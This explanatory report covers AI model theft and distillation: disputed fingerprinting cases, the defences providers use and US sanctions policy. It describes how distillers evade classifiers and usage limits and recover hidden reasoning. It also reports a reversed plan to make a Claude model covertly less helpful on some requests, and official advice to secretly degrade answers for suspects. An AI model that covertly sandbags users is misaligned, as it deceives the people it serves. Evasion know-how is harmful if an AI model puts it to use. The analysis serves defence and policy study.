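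Liu and colleagues created images that many independent models misclassified in the same way. An accuser could present these as its secret test images, and an independently trained model would then appear to be a copy. The attack worked against every ownership test of this type that they tried, and against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

An accuser can rule this out by fixing its evidence in advance. Larkmoor could give an independent body a sealed copy of its questions and answers when it releases Lark, and later open the copy in court. Chain & Hash goes further by choosing the secret answers from a list with a hash function, a calculation whose result nobody can control. Larkmoor then couldn't pick answers that it knew other models would give.

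The dates also help if the thief claims to be the owner. Someone who steals Lark can plant their own questions in the copy and accuse Larkmoor of theft. But the copy would give the planted answers to both sets of questions, while Larkmoor's original would give them only for Larkmoor's set.

Honest accusers can also be wrong, usually because they have not checked how similar unrelated models are. Two public disputes depended on that question.

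### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis claiming that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B is not a mixture-of-experts model, but the group alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" it by reusing its weights in a mixture-of-experts design and training the result further.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, looked for evidence of copying in the spread of models' attention weights. They calculated the standard deviation of each of the four kinds of attention weight in every layer and plotted the values from the first layer to the last, which gave four curves per model. They then calculated the correlation between different models' curves, where 1 means identical shapes. Pangu and Qwen scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs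 among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

They also included models whose ancestry was public. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B from Llama 3.1 70B, and the two models' curves were almost identical. Alibaba built Qwen1.5-MoE by upcycling a smaller Qwen model, and the curves were still very similar. Qwen1.5-MoE was a good control because they accused Huawei of the same kind of conversion.

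Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers had also found a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei answered that it used some open-source code and had labelled it as the licences require (The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The notice is good evidence that Huawei used Qwen code, which Qwen's licence may well have allowed, but it doesn't show that Huawei used the weights.

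Known derivatives keep their parent's curves, but proving copying also requires that unrelated models have different ones, and the evidence for that is weaker. Yoon and colleagues report correlations from 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family. Alibaba presumably trained the different sizes of Qwen separately, so a similar training recipe may be enough to produce a score near Pangu's. Each curve also has only one point per layer and often changes gradually with depth, so chance resemblance is much more likely than in a comparison of millions of individual weights.

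*Who Built This Model?* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. On models of independent origin, HuRef's scores stayed near zero, as they should, but a method labelled PDF, apparently the one Yoon and colleagues used, gave high scores. A test that gives high scores to both related and unrelated models can't identify a copy.

Yoon and colleagues also presented the Pangu result as proof that their fingerprint survives 13 trillion tokens of further training, the amount Huawei said it had used. This assumes that Pangu came from Qwen, which is the point in dispute. None of their known derivatives shows that the fingerprint survives that much training. Llemma, in Zhu and colleagues' separate study, had only 750 billion tokens of further training.

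In a follow-up, HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint* listed more similarities and argued that one or two kinds of overlap could be coincidence, but not so many. But if a shared training recipe explains one similar curve, it may explain several, so the overlaps shouldn't be counted as independent evidence of copying.

The accusers' analysis then disappeared from GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about the figure of 0.927 for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models. Comparing individual units would have been much more informative than another set of curves. Zhu and colleagues' tougher test can compare models of different designs. The published evidence justifies suspicion of Huawei but does not prove the claim.

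### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, similarly claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean competitor Upstage, seemed to derive from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). The South Korean government had chosen Solar Open for a programme to build Korean models from scratch, and was about to eliminate one of the programme's five teams.

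Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, according to KoreaTechDesk. LayerNorm keeps the numbers passing through a model within a steady range. Its weights are a small set of multipliers that start at 1 and mostly remain positive. Two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even when their details don't match. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, although one rises and the other falls. Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each list's average, gives −1.

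Ko's company, Sionic AI, later revised its claim. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* added two controls that the first analysis had lacked, INTELLECT-3, which its developer had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE. The table shows each pair's figures at the layer where the two models were most alike.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
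|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Known derivative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM and Solar Open | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar Open was as close to Microsoft's model as to Zhipu's GLM by cosine similarity, and it looked nothing like the known derivative by Pearson correlation. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM, in case Upstage had reordered the layers, and found no match. It concluded that LayerNorm weights could not prove that one model was derived from another, and recommended methods such as HuRef and REEF.

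Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, held a public briefing on 2 January, before the revision came out, Digital Today reported. Kim called the similarity a statistical illusion. He also said the two models' tokenizers shared only about 80,000 entries, or 41% of Solar Open's, while tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%.

Upstage's argument about size was poor. Kim said that the disputed weights made up only 0.0004% of the model, and that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different. But Ko had not compared the rest, so Ko's figures could not show whether it was different.

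Kim's strongest evidence was Upstage's training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They showed a model that began with random weights, made very large prediction errors and gradually improved. A fine-tuned copy of GLM would have predicted text well from the start. Someone could invent a log, but it would be much harder to forge a series of working checkpoints that lead from random weights to the published model. Yiruike could not produce adequate training records in the comic-face case.

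South Korea's science ministry counted a model as built from scratch only if its weights began as random numbers and its developer could trace the whole of its training. Reusing any trained weights would disqualify it. The ministry ordered a further check of Upstage's model, Solar Open. In August 2026, Upstage reached the third stage of the ministry's programme along with LG AI Research and SK Telecom (최 (2026), in *LG AI·SKT·업스테이지, 정부 독자 AI 기반모델 2차 평가 통과…모티프는 탈락*).

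## How providers try to prevent copying, and what it costs

Providers prefer to prevent copying because an owner can prove it only after it has happened, and may then be unable to recover any money from a company abroad. Someone who wants the whole model has to get past the security around its weights, while a distiller has to open accounts, keep them open, and collect answers good enough to train on.

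### Securing the weights

RAND's 2024 study identified 38 distinct ways to obtain a model's weights. It advised developers to keep every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer employees access. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its weights. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave its most sensitive systems.

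Limiting a server's outgoing traffic works because the weights are much larger than the answers. A token is about four characters, so a server writing 10,000 tokens a second sends only about 40 kilobytes of plain text a second. Suppose Larkmoor, the invented owner of the closed model Lark, capped a server's outgoing traffic at one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second. Customers would still get their answers, but a thief would need about 144 days to copy a file the size of Kimi K3's, instead of three and a half hours. Deleting half the experts first would cut that to 72 days, but the thief would have to do it on Larkmoor's machines.

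The cap does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, and Larkmoor has to lift the cap whenever it moves the model between data centres. Once the file has been stolen, only a defence built into the model could help. The entangled experts that Guha Neogi and colleagues proposed are one such defence, but they are at an early stage.

Customers lose almost nothing when a provider guards its model's weights, because they don't need the weights file. The provider's own researchers do need it, so they have to get more approvals and work with fewer copies.

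### Identity checks and usage limits

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its advanced models, and said one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Students and small companies now have more to prove before they can start work, and some honest applicants lack the required documents.

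Identity checks probably raise a distiller's costs more often than they keep the distiller out, since merchants already sell accounts in bulk to transfer stations. If a verified account costs $20 on the grey market, the roughly 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba would cost $500,000, or under two cents for each of the 28.8 million exchanges. The checks work much better when the provider also detects misuse quickly. If Anthropic had closed every account after 100 exchanges, the same campaign would have needed 288,000 accounts, at a cost of 20 cents per exchange.

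Usage limits have a similar weakness. Distillers stay under them by using pools of accounts, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The accounts linked to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A coding assistant can send that many requests while fixing a single bug, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped ordinary programmers.

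### Detecting distillation traffic

Providers can look at how an account behaves as well as how much it uses. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI listed warning signs that include automated activity around the clock and one account being used from many internet addresses, according to CyberInsider. But eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) cautions that heavy business use can produce some of the same signs.

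Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to detect distillation from the content of requests. The sample prompt it published asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any analyst might send that prompt once, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

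A classifier that judged each request alone would mostly flag legitimate requests. Suppose Larkmoor receives 10 million requests, one in a thousand of them for distillation, and its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 distillation requests and 99,900 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten flagged requests would be legitimate.

Larkmoor would do better to judge whole accounts. Out of 100 requests, the classifier would flag about one from an honest customer and about 95 from a full-time distiller. Transfer stations reduce this difference by mixing distillation requests with ordinary ones. If one request in 20 from a station's account is for distillation, the classifier will flag about six in 100.

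The mistakes also affect the same customers repeatedly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that distillers ask a strong model to explain in detail how it grades other models' answers. A company that uses Claude to check its own customer-service chatbot sends nearly the same request every day, and could trigger the classifier every time.

No single provider sees all of a campaign that runs through several companies' models, so the NSA, CISA and FBI want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers of API access to compare what they see. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not specify who should bring the companies together.

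### Hidden reasoning and preserved thinking

A distiller who avoids detection may still not get the most useful material, the reasoning behind the answers, because providers of closed models usually show customers only a summary of it or nothing at all. However, distillers have found ways to recover some of the hidden reasoning.

Anthropic responded with a change that it explains in *Preserved thinking*. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks". In a longer conversation, the customer's software sends these blocks back with each new message, along with everything that came before, so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if any of these have changed.

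On some models, a second check ties the reasoning to the account that created it or to a linked account, such as one in the same parent organisation. If a request contains reasoning from any other account, the service processes the request without that reasoning. This makes it harder for distillers to move saved conversations to new accounts after a ban. It also protects privacy when someone leaks or shares a transcript, because the encrypted reasoning may contain personal information that nobody can see by inspecting the file.

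| Model | API accounts subject to the context check | Reasoning tied to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Those created from 31 August 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Those created from 31 August 2026 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Those created from 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Those created from 31 August 2026 | Yes |

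The context check also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. On four of the models, the check does not cover accounts opened before 31 August, which are presumably now worth more to a reseller than new ones.

Anthropic accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to change the earlier part of a conversation. The most common is probably compaction, where an agent on a long task replaces old messages with a summary. Anthropic offers its own compaction tool, and a way to add or remove tools without editing earlier messages. Developers can put off rewriting their software by having the service drop the affected reasoning, but Claude then answers without it and may write significantly more tokens, which the customer pays for. Users of Anthropic's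 own apps, including Claude Code, don't have to change anything.

After the change, distillers can still collect Claude's ordinary answers and have another model write reasoning to fit them.

### Weaker answers for suspects

A provider can close an account it suspects of distillation, but the distiller then knows to open another. The September advisory (AA26-251A) recommends that providers subtly alter the answers instead, so that distillers gain less from them.

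SecureWorld lists three kinds of alteration in the agencies' advice: shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and changes of style. CyberInsider adds that a provider could send the requests to a less capable model, and that the agencies meant these measures for cases where the provider is highly confident. A distiller who received a weaker model's answers would be paying for one teacher and training on another, much like a customer cheated by a transfer station.

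The agencies advise providers not to inform the suspects, who could detect the change and get round it. They want providers to inform AI safety researchers and outside evaluators, whose work depends on knowing which model they are testing. But a provider can inform only the researchers it recognises, and an evaluator who opens an ordinary account and sends 5,000 test questions at full speed looks much like a distiller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used the official APIs as their standard when they tested shadow APIs. If a provider had weakened those answers, the comparison would have been unfair to the resellers, and nobody could have detected the problem.

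The Next Web objected that the agencies were advising companies to degrade service for people they suspect, without proof. SecureWorld added that honest heavy users might now wonder whether they were already getting worse answers.

Countermeasures may not stay secret for long either. The agencies reported that the distillers already run quality checks to detect them. These checks can catch wrong answers, or a sudden fall in quality when a provider moves an account to a weaker model, but they would have more trouble with correct answers reached through unhelpful reasoning.

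### Anthropic's reversal over Claude Fable 5

Three months before the advisory, Anthropic tried something similar for a different purpose and dropped it within days. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in the system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards, that it would quietly make the model less helpful with certain requests about developing frontier AI. Willison (2026) quoted the passage, which lists methods such as rewriting the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals and applying a small fine-tuned add-on. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

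Critics objected that users expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them it won't (Fortune, 2026). On 11 June the technology site Engadget reported that Anthropic had backtracked on a policy that "sabotaged" researchers' work (Dent, 2026). Anthropic apologised and said users would see when it sent a flagged request to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

The system card lists distillation attempts among the requests that Anthropic was already handling in ways users could see, which contradicts WinBuzzer's (2026) description of the hidden measure as a defence against distillation. The episode is still a fair test of how customers react to hidden weakening. They reacted badly, even though Anthropic had published the policy and expected it to affect very few of them.

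WinBuzzer reported that visible safeguards may be easier to probe, and may wrongly stop more honest requests while the classifiers improve. Seeing each switch to Opus 4.8 can help a distiller learn which wordings trigger it, but it also lets an honest researcher rephrase the question, use another company's model or complain.

### Answers that teach badly

Researchers have looked for a way to give everyone useful answers that make poor training data. If that worked well, a provider would not need to identify distillers.

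In 2025 Yash Savani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed antidistillation sampling, which changes how a model picks each token. The provider keeps a small open model as a stand-in for the unknown student, and a second copy whose weights it has nudged slightly so that it does worse at some task, such as mathematics. If the worsened copy likes a token more than the ordinary copy does, a student that learned to write that token would probably get worse too. The method gives each possible token i a harm score:

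D(i) = (ln s′(i) − ln s(i)) ÷ e

Here s(i) is the probability the ordinary stand-in gives the token, s′(i) is the probability the worsened copy gives it, and e is the size of the nudge. The provider multiplies the score by a strength setting k, adds the result to the real model's logit for that token, and converts the logits into probabilities as usual.

In the earlier example, the model chooses between three options with logits of 4, 2 and 1, and picks them 84%, 11% and 4% of the time. If their harm scores are −1, 1 and 0, setting k to 1 changes the logits to 3, 3 and 1, which makes the first two options equally likely, at 47% each. With k at 0.5, the model chooses the first option 69% of the time and the second 25%.

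The effect on the user depends on the second option. Choosing between "so" and "therefore" does no harm, but if the second option is a wrong digit, choosing it introduces a mistake. The provider can adjust k to trade the quality of its own answers against the harm to student models.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of maths problems, using as the teacher a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The student was a Llama model and the stand-in a Qwen model, so the provider did not need to guess which model the student would be. With a small loss in the teacher's accuracy, the student ended up much less accurate than one trained on ordinary traces. Making the teacher choose its words more randomly, without the method, reduced the student's accuracy much less for the same loss in the teacher's.

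Running a small stand-in model twice for every token adds little to the computation needed to run a very large model. But the experiment covered only small models and mathematics, and a provider would need a separate measure of harm for each skill it wanted to protect.

Other researchers rewrite the reasoning after the model has produced it, without changing the model's choices. Jiayu Ding and colleagues (2025) noticed that a reader mainly wants the conclusions from a reasoning trace, whereas a student model also learns from the asides in which the teacher talks itself through the problem. Their method removes that self-talk and changes the order of the intermediate conclusions. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 46.88% on the 2024 AIME maths competition after training on rewritten traces, compared with 54.17% after training on the originals.

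That is a loss of about seven points, or a little over two of the competition's 30 questions. It would not stop a serious competitor. The user still gets most of the information in the original trace, which is more than they get from providers that publish only a short summary.

In 2026 Xinhang Ma and colleagues reported a stronger effect from simply instructing a language model to rewrite the traces. The teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. The rewriting could also leave a watermark, which they detected in student models with essentially no false alarms.

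A distiller could discard the altered reasoning, keep the correct answers, and have an open model write new reasoning for them. The *TraceForge* experiments suggest this may work just as well. Rewritten traces are therefore most useful against distillers who train on whatever they collect. A provider can be certain of spoiling the answers too only by making some of them wrong, which no honest customer would accept.

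### Signs that the defences are working

Anthropic's first round of defences did not stop the distillation campaigns against Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges by three companies. By September, it was counting nearly 200 million in five campaigns, including 151 million from Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Some of the increase may come from better detection.

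In October, Anthropic reported a cut of 90 to 99%. That could still leave up to 20 million of 200 million exchanges, more than Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February.

The best evidence from outside the providers is a Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two unnamed people said that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. One attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

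If this is right, the defences have delayed a strong competitor. But the claim comes from one person, who did not say how much of the delay the safeguards caused. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and an increase of that size could delay any developer. A company that has missed a deadline may also prefer to blame its rivals.

The same person said a new American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips abroad could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it explains the expected further delay better than the original delay. Moonshot's warning that its releases could come a year or more apart, instead of every six months, was about losing overseas computing, not about safeguards.

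On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, the safeguards delayed one very large model while Z.ai improved a smaller one by other means.

Effective defences against distillation could also make other kinds of copying more attractive, because a developer that can no longer learn much from Claude's answers has more reason to want the model's weights. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes distillation as one of three ways Chinese developers try to make up for their shortage of chips, along with industrial espionage and getting computing power by other routes, including smuggling.

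### Researchers and open models

Large companies can deal with most of the problems these defences cause. A bank that uses Claude has a contract, a verified identity and someone at Anthropic to call when a classifier flags its traffic. A doctoral student studying how models reason may have none of these, and may want what the defences are designed to withhold, such as long reasoning traces and thousands of answers to similar questions. If providers approve researchers one by one, they also choose who gets to examine their products.

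Small developers of open models lose a source of training data. They can distil open models instead, but many of those are Chinese, so American providers' defences may make American open models more dependent on Chinese developers.

Developers of open-weight models can use almost none of these defences. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 needs no account, has no classifier monitoring their use, and can read all of the model's reasoning and output probabilities. Moonshot, its developer, can attach a licence and perhaps plant a fingerprint, but it cannot slow copying.

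Open models also limit what closed providers can achieve with these defences, because a distiller shut out of Claude can turn to the best open model, which Mozilla estimates is about four months behind. The defences mainly protect a closed model's abilities until an open model has them too.

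## Government measures against foreign copying

A judgment against a company in China is usually worth little to an American developer, and better security only reduces how much a distiller can collect. The US government can act without a lawsuit or the copier's cooperation. It can forbid American companies to sell chips to the copier, freeze the copier's US property, and press other countries to close the proxy services that sell it access to the model. For example, if a rival in Shenzhen distilled Lark, a model made by the fictional company Larkmoor, the Commerce Department could cut the rival off from American suppliers as soon as officials agreed to do so.

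Such decisions also need less proof than a lawsuit. The Commerce Department can add a company to its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence if it has only reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy. The evidence can stay secret, which suits cases built on account records and intelligence but prevents the company from answering it properly.

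### The White House memorandum

Kratsios signed the distillation memo, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised to tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, including the tactics and people involved, to help the companies coordinate their defences, and to develop best practices with industry. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable, but the memo imposed no penalties and did not commit the administration to any.

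Officials soon acted on the milder promises. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which could matter because some of the proxy services operate outside China. It also sent a formal message to Beijing. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published the names, techniques and advice in a joint advisory, which described the distillers' tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", as Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

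### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, which the Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. The introduced text defines a model extraction attack as extracting a closed American model's abilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also do at least one of these things:

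- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's answers to build another model

Breaking the terms of service is therefore enough to count as an attack, even for a paying customer using its own name. Owners would define an attack each time they wrote their terms, as Sokhansanj feared. The bill protects only research that the owner has approved, though FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement from a lobbying group that favours a tougher policy on China, argues that it protects legitimate research. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) agrees that existing law is probably too weak against state-affiliated campaigns, but calls for changes so that the bill does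 not discourage legitimate research.

Officials could infer a distiller's purpose from the volume and coordination of its queries, their focus on particular skills, or their timing relative to another model's development. Anthropic relied on much the same evidence against MiniMax. But a company comparing Claude with its own coding model before a launch might show some of the same patterns.

The bill's penalties apply to "entities of concern", which include anyone foreign in China or Russia and any other foreign company that carries out an extraction attack. A Toronto start-up that trained on GPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms could therefore be put on a public list of attackers, while Elon Musk's xAI, which also distilled OpenAI's models, could not be listed because it is American.

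The bill also covers foreign resellers who knowingly provide accounts to people whom a model's owner excludes because of their location. A transfer station would be covered even if all its customers were students using the model for homework. The bill exempts services that only disguise a user's location so that people can speak freely online. It would do little about stolen weights, because its definition concerns querying, and nothing about pruned copies of open-weight models.

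### From assessment to sanctions

If the bill passed, the Secretary of State would have 180 days to determine, with other agencies, which foreign entities had carried out extraction attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts. The assessment would also cover any help from foreign governments, the number of attempted attacks in the previous two years and the harm they did. The Commerce Department would send Congress the findings within 210 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and update them every year for three years.

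According to Just Security, this paperwork would be valuable mainly because it could establish how much each Chinese developer depends on distillation. That finding would help officials fit the penalty to the conduct and make the accusations harder to dismiss.

The State Department would also publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List, naming those that had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. The department could not reveal a model owner's confidential information without permission, so it might list a company without showing why.

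A committee of officials from several departments would then vote on whether to add the attackers to the Entity List, along with affiliates linked to them by at least 50% ownership. Officials can already hold such a vote, so the bill would mainly force them to decide. The bill as introduced appears to limit the vote to attacks made after the assessment is complete, so a developer that stopped distilling before then would escape it.

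The president could go further and freeze the American property of any entity identified, including for earlier attacks, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This law lets a president block transactions with foreigners in a declared emergency. The bill makes the freeze optional, which Just Security considers a strength. A president could offer to delay sanctions if a Chinese developer agreed to close its false accounts, which would be impossible if sanctions were automatic. But the president could also do nothing, and Just Security acknowledges that American responses to Chinese intellectual-property theft have long been disappointing.

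### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In August two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a similar bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which went to the Senate Banking Committee. It would direct the government to expose foreign distillers and authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them, according to Senator Bill Hagerty's office in *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026). In October, Johnson (2026) reported a milder proposal in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. It would have the standards agency NIST help companies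 counter distillation.

None of these had become law by early December, despite support from both parties. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass H.R. 8283. Its supporters' best hope was the annual defence bill, to which Congress often attaches other legislation. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported.

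Negotiators released a final text of the defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists three acts in it that concern China and chips: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. They target sales of advanced Nvidia chips, chip smuggling and exports of chip-making equipment. The absence of H.R. 8283 from this list suggests that negotiators left it out but does not prove it, because a news summary could easily have passed over a shorter provision. Both houses still had to vote on the defence bill.

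### Entity listings and the chip-access rule

The United States does not appear to have put any developer on the Entity List for distillation. Officials considered listing DeepSeek but did not do so. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, when it was called Zhipu, but the Commerce Department listed it for helping to modernise China's armed forces.

A listing restricts what others may send the company. It does not freeze the company's money or stop Americans from buying from it or downloading its models. It also did not traditionally stop a listed company from renting time on American chips in another country's data centre, because the chips never went to the company.

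On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to close that route with a rule that requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips overseas. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. After the rule took effect, data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, although there may be other reasons for the fall too.

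The rule is the strongest measure the government has taken, and it may delay Chinese models. But it applies whether or not a company has distilled anything, and it could make distillation more attractive, because a developer that loses access to rented chips gains more from training on another model's answers. Restricting chips therefore works better if American developers also make their models harder to distil.

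### Antitrust law and shared warnings

A developer that bans a network of false accounts would like to warn its competitors, who may be serving the same people, but antitrust law makes company lawyers wary. Courts would probably judge such warnings by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Just Security expects narrow exchanges of security information to pass this test, but lawyers would have to assess each one separately.

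The Law Reform Institute, whose employee wrote the Just Security article, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for antitrust guidance on distillation. In 2014 the two agencies stated that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and a year later Congress wrote an exemption into law. The institute recommends that a statute also follow the guidance on distillation, because a later administration could withdraw guidance more easily than Congress could repeal a statute.

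Representative Bob Latta proposed such an exemption in June as an amendment to the defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). On 23 July, the day after the House passed that bill, Latta and three colleagues introduced the exemption as separate legislation, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The timing suggests that the House had left his amendment out of the defence bill. Senator Adam Schiff's office said in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) that the act would protect companies that share information in good faith solely to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemption. Google is among the act's supporters.

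The act would also let developers agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, if they gave written notice first. That is a much larger exception, because antitrust law normally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back products. Congress could help companies trace false accounts without granting this exception.

Even narrow sharing carries a risk for customers. If Larkmoor wrongly flags a small research group and passes its details to three competitors, the group may lose access to every leading model at once, possibly without ever learning why.

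### Whether sanctions would deter copying

Supporters of sanctions want to make distillation cost more than it yields. If distilling Lark would save a rival $50 million and the rival sees a one-in-five chance of punishment, the penalty would have to cost it more than $250 million to deter it. A company with customers in Europe, suppliers in the United States and bank accounts in dollars could easily lose that much, but one that sells mainly in China and gives its models away abroad might not.

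The case of Z.ai comes closest to testing whether the Entity List deters distillation, and the result is discouraging. Z.ai had been on the list for well over a year when it released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be about six months behind OpenAI, and the agencies accuse it of distilling American models as late as mid-2026. However, the government had listed it for other reasons and did not offer to remove it if it stopped distilling. A company already on the list has less to fear from another such penalty, so deterring it would probably require freezing its assets.

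Sanctions on one developer may also fail to reach others that learn from it. Just Security cites an analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which argues that other Chinese developers pick up extracted abilities from published methods and open-weight models. Sanctioning Moonshot, for example, would not take Kimi K3 out of circulation.

China could retaliate, as its Commerce Ministry threatened to do after the September advisory. In September 2025 the US extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced much tighter controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets in cars and weapons. After Trump met Xi that autumn, each government suspended its measure for a year. H.R. 8283 would apply the same half-ownership test to distillers' affiliates, so officials have good reason to expect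 a dispute over a few AI companies to spread to other industries.

American companies would bear some of the cost directly. Entity listings would oblige cloud providers, sellers of API access and sites that host models to check their customers for ties to a listed developer. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, expected the committee's version to affect very few people or companies. It estimated that the bill would cost private businesses far less than $214 million a year and the government $35 million through 2031. But it made these estimates in May, before Anthropic and the agencies accused Alibaba, a huge online retailer that does business with many American merchants. Freezing Alibaba's assets would affect far more companies than freezing those of a specialist AI developer.

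American products built on Chinese models raise the hardest legal questions. If the president froze Moonshot's assets, an American business large enough to need a separate agreement to sell Kimi K3 could no longer pay Moonshot for one. A smaller business that has downloaded the weights pays Moonshot nothing, but it might still be dealing in Moonshot's property by relying on its licence. That depends partly on whether Moonshot owns anything in the published weights, which is unsettled. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. Nobody has established whether it covers model weights.

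The Treasury could avoid much of this disruption with a general licence, a standing permission for anyone to carry out a certain kind of transaction. The licence could let Americans keep using models they already have, and give companies that pay a sanctioned developer time to switch. Just Security recommends measures of this kind. A broad licence would protect the start-ups that depend on Kimi, but it would also weaken the penalty by preserving Moonshot's American users and much of its influence.
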